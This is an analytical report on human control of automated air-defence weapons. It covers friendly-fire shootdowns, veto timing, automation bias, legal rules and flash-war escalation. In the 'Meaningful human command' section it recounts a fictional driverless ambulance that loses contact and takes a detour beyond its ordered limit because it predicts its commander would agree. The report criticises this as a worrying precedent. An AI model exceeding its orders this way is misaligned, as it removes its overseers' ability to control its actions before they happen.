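Earlier detection helps more because it gives a crew time to identify an object before it looks like an urgent threat. The jets in the Gettysburg case had taken off from a ship in the cruiser's own group, and the cruiser could in principle have tracked them all evening.

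The crews of the Stark and the Vincennes had time and good data. The Stark's officers watched the jet for minutes without acting. The Vincennes's crew received altitude readings that contradicted its belief, but reported the opposite of what they showed. A few more minutes of the same readings might have helped a calmer crew, but there is little reason to think lack of time was this crew's main problem.

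### Would more automation have prevented them?

Whether faster automation would have helped depends on whether the machine's data were right. Where they were wrong, a faster machine would have made the same mistake sooner. Patriot had already classified the Tornado as a missile, so taking the crew out of the decision would only have eliminated the last chance to correct the error. Patriot fired on the F/A-18 without a person's decision, in response to a missile that didn't exist.

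The Gettysburg is a less certain example. If Aegis had been in Auto-Special with a rule to fire at any approaching track without an IFF reply, it would very likely have fired at the same jets. Adding a minimum speed of 200 m/s might have spared them, because a jet preparing to land usually flies at 130 m/s or less, under half the speed of the slow missile in the worked example. The same minimum would have excluded flight 752, despite the launcher's false bearing. It would also exclude slow attack drones, so the crew would need a separate rule for those.

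The Vincennes shootdown is the strongest case for automation. The recordings show that Aegis recorded the aircraft's altitude and civilian code correctly, but the crew reading them got both wrong. A program that checked these readings against the claim that the aircraft was a diving F-14 would have found the contradiction in a fraction of a second. Even without control of the missiles, it might have prevented the attack by warning the captain on his screen that the aircraft was climbing.

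Automatic fire might also have helped Stark on 17 May, provided the Phalanx gun had a clear line of fire. But leaving Phalanx in automatic mode throughout the patrol would have put other aircraft at risk. Iraqi jets had flown past American ships many times without attacking, and airliners and friendly aircraft also flew over the Gulf. The accidents involving the Missouri and the A-6 show that the risk was real.

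None of the seven cases in the table clearly shows an automatic shot that would have prevented a false alarm, since firing sooner can only prevent a missed threat. In several of them, a computer could have made a check that nobody made.

### Would better identification data have prevented them?

Better data would have helped in more of these cases than either of the other remedies:

| Case | More time | More automation | Better identification data |
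|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | Little help | Perhaps, if Phalanx had a clear shot | Little help, since the crew knew whose jet it was |
| Vincennes | Perhaps | Yes, as a check on the crew | The data were right; a clearer display would have helped |
| Patriot and Tornado | Probably | No | Yes |
| Patriot and F/A-18 | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Flight 752 | Probably | Only with a rule on speed or height | Yes |
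| Gettysburg | Perhaps, for the second shot | Probably not with a rule based on IFF | Yes |
| Kuwait | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The data needed to prevent these mistakes were often easy to obtain. Identifying Flight 752 required a correctly aligned launcher and a list of departures from the nearest airport. Identifying the Tornado required a working IFF set, or at least software written for the missiles that Iraq might fire. On the Gettysburg, a reliable record of which jets had landed would have contradicted the belief that none were still in the air.

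Adding a second source helps only if it fails independently of the first. Suppose IFF and the data link each fail to mark a friendly aircraft 1 time in 20. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 400. If a single software fault or neglected maintenance job disables both, they can fail together as often as 1 time in 20. The Gettysburg's crew had both kinds of equipment, but both had been unreliable for weeks and few people had reported the problems.

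A ship should therefore monitor its own identification systems and alert the crew when they stop working. This is easy to check when friendly aircraft are known to be nearby. If a ship has ten American jets on its radar but receives IFF replies from only seven, its operators should stop treating a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, and any automatic rule that depends on IFF should switch off.

Requiring stricter identification before firing also carries a risk, as the attack on Stark illustrates. The ship's officers already knew that the jet was Iraqi, and no IFF reply or flight plan would have revealed that the pilot was about to shoot. If the Navy had told them to hold fire until they were certain he was hostile, they would have had to wait until he launched a missile.

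## Can a person supervise a weapon that acts within seconds?

A person can supervise an automatic weapon only if she has time to stop it. Suppose the ship's computer announces each target and counts down before it fires. The sailor on watch can veto a mistaken shot if:

countdown > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to press stop

If the weapon is slow to obey the button, that delay belongs on the right-hand side too.

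### The veto in a 14-second window

Suppose the sailor needs 1 second to notice the alarm, 1 second to decide and half a second to press the button. Working out what the track is takes longest. In *Hands on the Trigger*, Americans for Responsible Innovation estimates that people need at least about 3 seconds to understand a situation even minimally, and that they gain little after about 7. With all the steps included, a quick check would take about 5.5 seconds and a careful one about 9.5.

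The fast missile in the worked example left the crew 14 seconds, before subtracting system delays. If the computer could use all 14 as a countdown, the operator would have time to check a single track either quickly or carefully. When several tracks appear at once, she notices one alarm but has to examine the tracks one at a time, taking 4.5 seconds for each quick check or 8.5 for each careful one.

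| Countdown | Tracks she can check quickly | Tracks she can check carefully |
|---|---|---|
| 57 seconds (slow missile, 10 seconds of system delays) | 12 | 6 |
| 14 seconds (fast missile, no system delays) | 2 | 1 |
| 6 seconds (fast missile, 8 seconds of system delays) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 seconds (fast missile, 10 seconds of system delays) | 0 | 0 |

Suppose four tracks appear together and one is a friendly jet. An operator who checks them in random order during a 14-second countdown has a 50% chance of reaching the jet in time with quick checks and a 25% chance with careful ones. Displaying the most doubtful track first would help a lot, provided the computer could identify which of its labels were doubtful.

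The time operators take for a quick check also varies, so a countdown equal to the average would be too short about half the time. If the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the countdown would have to last about 8.8 seconds for operators to finish 95% of their checks.

The countdown also leaves time for fewer shots. A launcher that needs 5 seconds between shots can fire three times in 14 seconds if it starts at once, but only twice if it first waits 5.5 seconds. If each shot has an 80% chance of stopping a missile, the chance that a single missile gets through rises from 0.8% to 4%. A crew that can destroy its own interceptor in flight can avoid some of this delay by launching at once and using most of the interceptor's 8-second flight to check the target again, at the risk of wasting the interceptor.

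If the sailor can only veto an attack, the weapon fires when she answers late, which can kill a friendly pilot. Requiring her approval instead wouldn't give her any more time, but the weapon would hold fire if she was late, which could lose the ship. The better default depends on how many of the tracks are likely to be hostile.

### Would a legal minimum of five seconds help?

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that supervision with a human on the loop becomes rubber-stamping in combat, because operators trust the machine too readily and have too little time to question it. One of its examples is the Patriot battery that shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003. The officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" either didn't know or had forgotten that this would start an automatic engagement.

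That officer had only nominal control. But he didn't approve a recommendation to fire, so the case is better evidence of confusing controls than of rubber-stamping. The group also says that the operator in the Tornado shootdown had less than ten seconds, but according to the British inquiry the crew had about a minute. If the inquiry is right, lack of time explains less of that mistake.

The group wants Congress to guarantee a person at least 5 seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defences against time-critical attacks would be exempt. Before the military bought a system, its developers would also have to document what data they trained it on and where it was likely to fail.

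By the group's own reasoning, 5 seconds is very little, because an operator with 10 seconds or less can't process a recommendation and override it. With the times assumed above, noticing, deciding and pressing the button take 2.5 seconds. That leaves 2.5 seconds for understanding, less than the 3 seconds the group considers the minimum. The group does call the rule a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee of it.

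The 3-second and 7-second figures may not transfer to air defence either. One of the two studies cited for them is about drivers. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed volunteers animated traffic for 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to place the cars from memory. Their placement stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of the cars' speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. Telling whether an aircraft is climbing or diving is more like judging speed than position, so a crew might need longer than 7 seconds.

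Because of the exemption, the rule wouldn't apply to the ship. It would mostly affect weapons that attack, such as drones hunting for vehicles. Operators of these weapons often have minutes to decide. The group quotes Scharre's argument that for many such weapons a person can approve the target without much delay, since the weapon steers itself. Where that is true, requiring approval for each target would protect people better than a 5-second countdown.

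### Do people follow the machine when they shouldn't?

Even with enough time, a veto works only if the person is willing to overrule the machine. Two experiments published in 2024 tested automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

In a study in *Scientific Reports*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers play the operator of an armed drone. The volunteers saw eight pictures one after another, each for less than a second and with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to remember whether it showed enemies or allies and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the volunteers could change their answer.

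The robot's opinions were random. The volunteers' first answers were right about 70% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answers in well over half of cases, and their accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The task made their memories unreliable, so it made some sense to consider a second opinion, but they gave too much weight to random advice.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers respond the same way, a short introductory course might make them trust a system too much.

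Both experiments tested members of the public, not trained crews. The nearest military result, from Lushenko and Sparrow in 2024, is about preferences. They found that US military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where people directed the machines than in one where the machine gave directions, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). That doesn't show whether they would overrule a machine that was wrong.

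Time pressure should make people rely more on the machine because it weakens their own judgement without affecting the machine's. Suppose half of the tracks are hostile, the computer labels 95% of tracks correctly, and the operator's errors are independent of the computer's:

| Operator's accuracy | How often the computer is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 70% (a few seconds) | 89% |
| 90% (a minute) | 68% |
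| 97% (after a radio call) | 37% |

A hurried operator who follows the computer is therefore acting sensibly. But if she always follows it, her decisions are right 95% of the time, the same as the computer alone. In situations where the computer is right only half the time, deferring to it lowers her accuracy by 20 percentage points, probably without her knowing.

Americans for Responsible Innovation says research has established that automation bias grows when people have less time, and cites a 2004 paper by Cummings and a 2012 review in a medical informatics journal. The effect is plausible, but neither of the 2024 experiments was designed to measure it. A direct test would give the same crews the same tracks with 5, 15 and 60 seconds to respond, and count how often they accepted a label that the rest of the display contradicted.

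### Deciding before the attack

If the seconds before a shot are too few, people can make the decision earlier. Aegis crews already do this when they write firing rules before a deployment. For the ship off the busy coast, the captain might set these limits:

| What the captain fixes beforehand | Example | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | Below 50 m, faster than 250 m/s and heading for the ship | Firing at an airliner or a jet preparing to land |
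| Area | Within 20 km, but never in the approach lane to the carrier | Firing at returning aircraft |
| Duration | 20 minutes, then off unless the captain renews it | Leaving automatic mode on after the raid |
| Number of shots | Four different tracks, after which a person must approve more | One fault causing many wrong shots |
| Condition for switching on | Warning of a raid, and the position of every friendly aircraft confirmed | Forgetting that some jets are still in the air |
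| Default when identification data fail | Return to human approval if known friendly aircraft stop answering IFF | Treating a broken IFF set as a sign of an enemy |

Much of the safety comes from limiting how long automatic mode is on. In the earlier example, a ship beside a busy carrier, with automatic mode always on, would shoot at a friendly aircraft about once every 100 days. If automatic mode is on for 20 minutes a day and flights are spread evenly, this would happen about once every 20 years.

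But raids and friendly flights tend to coincide, because jets take off to meet the raid or return from the strike that provoked it. If traffic were five times the usual level during those 20 minutes, the ship would shoot at a friendly aircraft about once every four years.

The other limits have drawbacks too. The example ship needs about three shots per missile, so a cap of four shots would leave it almost defenceless against a salvo. A cap of four tracks is less dangerous, although the ship couldn't fire at a fifth missile until a person approved it. If the ship stops firing automatically whenever IFF fails, an enemy has a reason to jam IFF. The captain can reduce that risk by requiring IFF data only for tracks that could be aircraft. An object flying at 1,000 m/s a few metres above the water isn't an airliner, whether or not it replies to an IFF signal.

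### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues call this kind of arrangement "meaningful human command". They contrast it with "meaningful human control", a popular phrase in debates about autonomous weapons. Definitions of meaningful human control usually require trained operators, well-tested machines, clear accountability and a way for a person to intervene in time.

Hepworth and colleagues think requiring a person to step in defeats the purpose of autonomy, because it slows the machine down and depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to cut. They would instead treat the machine much like a subordinate under mission command, a military practice in which the commander states the aim and limits and lets subordinates work out the rest.

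In one fictional example, a driverless vehicle carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

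Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, which it probably is for an ambulance, but it is a worrying precedent for a weapon. The machine went beyond its orders when nobody could reach it, because it predicted that the commander would have agreed. A commander can approve a detour afterwards, but can't undo a missile strike. A weapon run this way would need the opposite default, so that losing contact never widened the conditions for firing.

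A more general objection is that officers who set conditions in advance can't foresee every situation a friendly aircraft might be in. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles didn't allow for a Tornado flying home with a failed IFF set. Ten yes-or-no facts about an aircraft, such as whether its IFF works, whether it is damaged and whether it has left its corridor, already give the officers 1,024 combinations to consider.

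A computer can test all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no facts almost instantly. It is harder to account for an eleventh fact that nobody listed, such as the sudden reassignment of the returning jets in the Gettysburg case. A rule written that morning would have assumed a different flight plan.

Crews can guard against some surprises by turning off automatic mode whenever the flight plan changes and leaving it off until someone has rechecked the rules. They can also reserve automatic mode for tracks that hardly any aircraft could produce and leave the rest to a person. This works for a very fast missile near the water. It works less well for a slow missile that flies like a jet, but a slow missile usually leaves more time for a person to check.

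### What the rules allow

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. It does not separately ban weapons that choose their own targets.

US Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets in "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on crewed bases and vehicles.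 Phalanx and Trophy fit this description well.

The directive doesn't set a minimum number of seconds that the supervisor must have. It also doesn't ban autonomous weapons that attack people, but these need the senior review because the exemption for materiel targets doesn't cover them. It requires a weapon to stop or request instructions if it can't complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended. The update ordered in June 2026 may change these provisions.

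The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict, and those designed or used to target people directly. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, it would limit all other autonomous weapons' targets, the area they work in and how long they stay active, and would require an effective way to switch them off. Cordula Droege, the organisation's director for international law, said that not every autonomous weapon needs banning, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026).

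A missile defence could meet those conditions, but as with the veto, the question is whether a person could use the off switch in time. A tank crew can switch Trophy off before an attack but not while a rocket is in the air. The Red Cross's rule would therefore prohibit Trophy if it meant that someone must be able to stop each shot, but allow it if it meant only that someone must be able to turn the system off.

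Countries have discussed the subject for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of governmental experts, covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Phalanx does all three in automatic mode, so that wording alone wouldn't distinguish a missile-defence system from a drone that targets people.

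The group agreed on a final report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the report requires control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through deletions and major changes at the last minute.

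Governments interpret the agreed words differently. Turkey said that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control of a weapon, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia supports human control but wants each state to choose its form. Under either position, a captain who approves firing rules in the morning could count as controlling a shot fired that evening.

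The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

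The experts now have two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", but the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

| Rule or proposal | Split-second defence against missiles | Autonomous attacks on people |
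|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian law in force | Allowed if it protects civilians as the law requires | No separate ban, but the same duties are much harder to meet |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Allowed without senior review for supervised local defence | Allowed only after senior review |
| Red Cross proposal | Allowed within limits | Banned |
| UN mandate of November 2026 | No new rule yet | No new rule yet |

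The Red Cross's ban on targeting people would do little to protect the people in the friendly-fire cases, because a weapon that fires at a jet or an airliner is aiming at an object, even though there are people inside. The Red Cross's limits on area and duration would protect them more, as would any rule requiring a crew to prove that its identification equipment is working.

### Who answers for the shot?

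Suppose an officer on the ship writes a firing rule at nine in the morning and the captain approves it at noon. At five, the IFF equipment starts to miss replies, and a technician notes the fault but tells nobody on watch. At six, the officer on watch switches on automatic mode with the captain's written authority. Twelve minutes later, the ship shoots down a friendly helicopter. Switching on automatic mode was the last human decision before the shot, and the officer who made it didn't know the helicopter existed.

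The UN human rights office has raised concerns about accountability in cases like this, according to Anews. Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of an accountability gap, because people made the chain of decisions that led to the weapon's use. In a draft from early 2026, the UN experts similarly wrote that responsibility cannot pass to machines and referred to a chain of human command and control, as Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) notes.

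They are right that people made every decision that led to the shot, but that doesn't establish which person was at fault, or whether anyone was. Each of the four people on the ship could say the mistake was someone else's, and the manufacturer may share the blame if its software hid the failure.

The answer also depends on the kind of responsibility. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a sailor or a computer fired. A criminal conviction usually requires proof that a particular person meant to do wrong or was reckless. A navy can remove a captain for poor judgement without proving either, as the US Navy did with the captain of the Gettysburg.

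Blame can be hard to assign even when a person fires. After the Vincennes shot down flight 655, the United States punished nobody, and in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. After flight 752, an Iranian court sentenced the commander of the launcher to 13 years in prison and nine others to shorter terms. Many of the families rejected the verdict as a way to protect more senior officials.

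Automatic fire makes blame harder to assign because it spreads the decision over more people and more hours. Armed forces can name the person responsible for each part before the weapon is activated. For the example ship, a log could record who approved the firing rule, which friendly aircraft they tested it against, who switched on automatic mode and who had to confirm that IFF was working. If the technician had logged the fault at five and the officer on watch had switched on automatic mode anyway, most of the blame would be the officer's. If nobody had the job of checking, the blame would belong to the captain, or to the navy that sent the ship out without requiring a check.

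## What happens when both sides automate their reactions?

If one navy removes human delay from its weapons, its rival has a reason to do the same, and both may end up in more danger. This is the main worry about the argument that navies should automate to compete with their rivals, which assumes that the faster side wins.

### The choice facing two rivals

Suppose two fleets patrol the same sea. Each navy can require a person's approval before its ships fire back at an attacker, or let them fire back automatically. In this invented scoring, a navy gains 3 points if its fleet is faster than the other and loses 6 if it is slower. Automation also makes an accidental battle more likely. For that risk, each navy loses 1 point if one fleet is automated and 4 if both are, because their weapons can then set each other off.

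| | Fleet B keeps the delay | Fleet B automates |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet A keeps the delay | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −7, B: 2 |
| Fleet A automates | A: 2, B: −7 | A: −4, B: −4 |

Fleet A does better by automating, whatever Fleet B does. If B keeps the delay, A scores 2 instead of 0, and if B automates, A scores −4 instead of −7. B faces the same choice, so both automate and score −4, although both would have scored 0 by keeping the delay. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

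The result depends on how much speed is worth and how often the machines make mistakes:

| Assumption | Automate if the rival keeps the delay? | Automate if the rival automates? |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | Yes (2 against 0) | Yes (−4 against −7) |
| More errors, so accidents cost 4 with one automated fleet and 9 with two | No (−1 against 0) | Yes (−9 against −10) |
| Many more errors, so accidents cost 6 and 14 | No (−3 against 0) | No (−14 against −12) |
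| Original accident costs, but speed makes no difference to the battle | No (−1 against 0) | No (−4 against −1) |

If the machines make somewhat more errors, each navy is content to wait to automate as long as it trusts the other to wait too, so inspections might be enough to hold both back. If they make many more, a navy shouldn't automate even if its rival does, because its own machines would add to the harm the rival's already cause it.

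Speed probably matters less in some cases, such as Ukraine's drone-boat campaign in the Black Sea. For nuclear weapons, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect of AI depends fundamentally on second-strike forces, which can retaliate after absorbing an attack. A government whose missile submarines would survive a first strike has less reason to answer a warning within minutes.

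However, a navy may not know which assumption is true. Noel Sharkey points out in Scientific American that each side has to keep its combat software secret, so neither can test how the two sides' weapons will interact.

### Flash war

In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Paul Scharre used the term "flash war" for a conflict that spirals out of control at machine speed, as automated systems respond to each other's responses before anyone can intervene.

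Sharkey gives a harmless example of such a spiral. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let programs set their prices for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book that usually sold for about $50. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out at the time that one program priced its copy just below the other's, while the second priced its copy about 27% above the first's. Each round of changes therefore raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, it takes only 55 rounds to get from $50 to the $23.7 million that one seller eventually asked.

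A military exchange could grow in the same way. Suppose side A answers each attack with a times the force it received, and side B with b times:

force after n exchanges = initial force × (a × b)^n

If a × b is less than 1, the fighting dies out. If a × b is 1.27, as with the book, 30 exchanges multiply the initial force by 1,300. Those exchanges take one minute if each lasts 2 seconds. If people spend 10 minutes on each exchange, they take five hours, which gives the two governments time to talk.

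Exchanges of 2 seconds are realistic for jamming or cyberattacks, but not for most weapons. A missile at 1,000 m/s takes 100 seconds to travel 100 km, and both sides would run out of missiles long before the thirtieth exchange. In Sharkey's fictional war of 2040, autonomous tanks are fast approaching Helsinki 22 minutes after the first accidental shot. But a tank at 70 km/h would cover only 26 km in that time, and Helsinki is more than 150 km from the Russian land border. A flash war fought with missiles and tanks would probably take minutes or hours, which could still be too fast for a government that doesn't yet know how the war started.

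### The 2010 stock-market crash

The term "flash war" comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. Scharre had already used the crash as a warning in testimony to the US Senate, published as CNAS's *Future of Warfare* (2015).

That afternoon, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts for nine minutes and then sold aggressively for three. Their selling raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster too. For the next minute and a half, these traders mostly traded contracts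 with each other.

The program wrongly treated volume as a sign of demand. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it would sell 1,800 in the next. If traders tripled the volume by passing contracts to each other, it would sell 5,400, even though no new buyer had appeared.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to the regulators' report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010). CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause had let traders enter, change or cancel orders. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well. The committee warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

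The pause applied only to the futures. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and a few traded for a penny. In June, regulators approved a rule requiring all American exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Regulators later replaced this rule with limits on how far a price can move.

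### Why nobody can halt a war this way

An exchange can pause trading because every order goes through its computers. It can also cancel trades afterwards, and traders accept its rules because they want to trade there again.

No such authority exists over two opposing fleets. Each government can switch off only its own weapons, and whichever does so first is in danger if the other keeps firing. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but any of its five permanent members can veto the demand, and even a unanimous vote takes far longer than an exchange of missiles. A five-second pause could also be fatal, because it would use up most or all of the time the ship in the worked example has to decide how to respond to the fast missile.

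In his 2015 testimony, Scharre suggested "human circuit breakers", people who can stop their own side's automated systems, even though this causes some delay. They could stop a weapon that malfunctions or is hacked. Although they couldn't make the enemy stop, a fight between two automated systems continues only if both keep responding, so if it began by accident, one side's restraint may be enough to end it.

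### The false alarm of 1983

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved satellite warnings of five American missiles, is the best-known example of a person interrupting such a chain. The warnings came one at a time, and by the fifth his screen had changed from "launch" to "missile strike". He reported a false alarm, though he was not certain it was one. He told the BBC in 2013, "I would not trust the computer."

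Waiting was useful because better evidence would soon be available. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet ground radar would have detected a real attack some minutes after the satellites did. The ship's crew may have no second sensor to wait for.

Sharkey claims that an autonomous system would have fired on the same data, but that depends on its rules. A machine that fired on any satellite warning would have started a nuclear war, while one that also required a radar detection would have waited, as Petrov did. War might not have followed even if Petrov had believed the warning, because his job was to report to his superiors, who could have doubted it themselves.

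Petrov's case can't show how often people get such decisions right. Even if officers in his position were right only 5% of the time, he could still have been right that night. People also remember the case because it ended well. A better test would give many officers and a machine following a sensible rule the same mix of real and false warnings, then compare their decisions.

### What wargames have tested

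Researchers have used wargames, in which people play the commanders, to look for accidental escalation. RAND, an American research organisation, reported on one such game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems and changed the settings to show resolve. The speed of the systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict.

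Using autonomy as a signal is risky because the threat is credible only if the weapons will fire without human approval. A government that switches them on to deter an attack also accepts a greater chance of an accident while tension is high.

RAND called its report exploratory, and one wargame can show only that such escalation is possible. To measure the effect of speed, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, adding human delay to half the games.

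In another RAND study, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated combat vehicles with fully autonomous ones in small battles. They changed the game's engagement statistics, so the results depend partly on how well they assumed each kind of vehicle would fight.

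More recently, *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reported on exercises about an attack of unknown origin. These exercises are useful for studying how officials work out who is attacking them, but they don't test how fast weapons should respond. No published exercise from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the same crisis with and without human delay.

### Does interception escalate less than retaliation?

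Supporters of automated defence can reply that a flash war needs weapons that strike back. A system that only intercepts incoming missiles fires nothing at the enemy, so its response in the formula for repeated exchanges is zero and the chain of reactions ends. If both fleets automate only their interceptors, each is better protected and neither has to fear an automatic counter-attack from the other.

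This is a good argument for separating the two functions, as Trophy does. One objection is that a government with a very good shield may be more willing to attack, because it has less to fear from retaliation. But that would be a deliberate choice, and people would have time to make it.

The argument is weaker when an interceptor hits a crewed aircraft. If the ship's automatic defence mistakes a rival's patrol aircraft for a missile and kills its crew, the rival sees an unprovoked attack, even though the ship's navy regards it as a failed interception. If the rival's ships then retaliate automatically, the mistaken interception starts the chain of attacks.

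When people decide how to respond, they often hold back. Turkey deliberately shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border in November 2015, and gunfire killed one of its crew as he parachuted down. Russia imposed economic sanctions but didn't attack Turkey. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Donald Trump said he had called off strikes on Iran ten minutes before they were due because killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

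The two shootdowns show how much can change between a loss and the response to it. An automatic system set to retaliate for the drone would have struck before anyone could weigh its loss against 150 lives. But both shootdowns were deliberate, so they don't show how a government would respond to an automated mistake.

Automatic interception is therefore least likely to start a war when it targets only objects that almost certainly carry no people and both sides leave retaliation to humans.

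### Brakes on escalation

Keeping humans in charge of retaliation has some political support. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

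Bessent's wording leaves unclear what counts as a major operation. A ship's gun firing at a missile presumably doesn't, but a ship's automatic counter-attack might not either, even if it started a war. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes a broader principle, that AI should always remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. A rival also can't easily check such a promise, because a software setting can determine whether the same ship needs approval to fire.

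Geographic limits are easier to check. If each ship fires automatically only at objects within 20 km, two ships that stay more than 40 km apart have no overlapping zones. The 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies is a precedent. It required ships to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other. But in narrow waters such as the Strait of Hormuz, which is less than 40 km wide at its narrowest, ships would have to shrink their zones or switch off automatic fire.

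Crisis channels let governments explain an accident before it leads to a second exchange. On 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). In November, Bessent described it as a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

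The US and China still have to decide what counts as an AI incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy analyst Paul Triolo said a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. He said both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

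These examples come mostly from civilian technology. If a ship's automatic defence shot down a patrol aircraft, its navy would need a reporting threshold that covered military accidents and an officer with authority to report one at once. The report would arrive too late to affect an exchange lasting seconds, but it could prevent another exchange if people on the other side were deciding whether to retaliate.

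The other government may also not answer the call. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. A government that does answer may not believe the explanation, since an attacker could also claim that its first shot was an accident. The calling government would be more convincing if it switched off the weapon involved, moved its ships back and shared the firing log. Moving ships back is the easiest of these for a rival to verify, but it can take hours.
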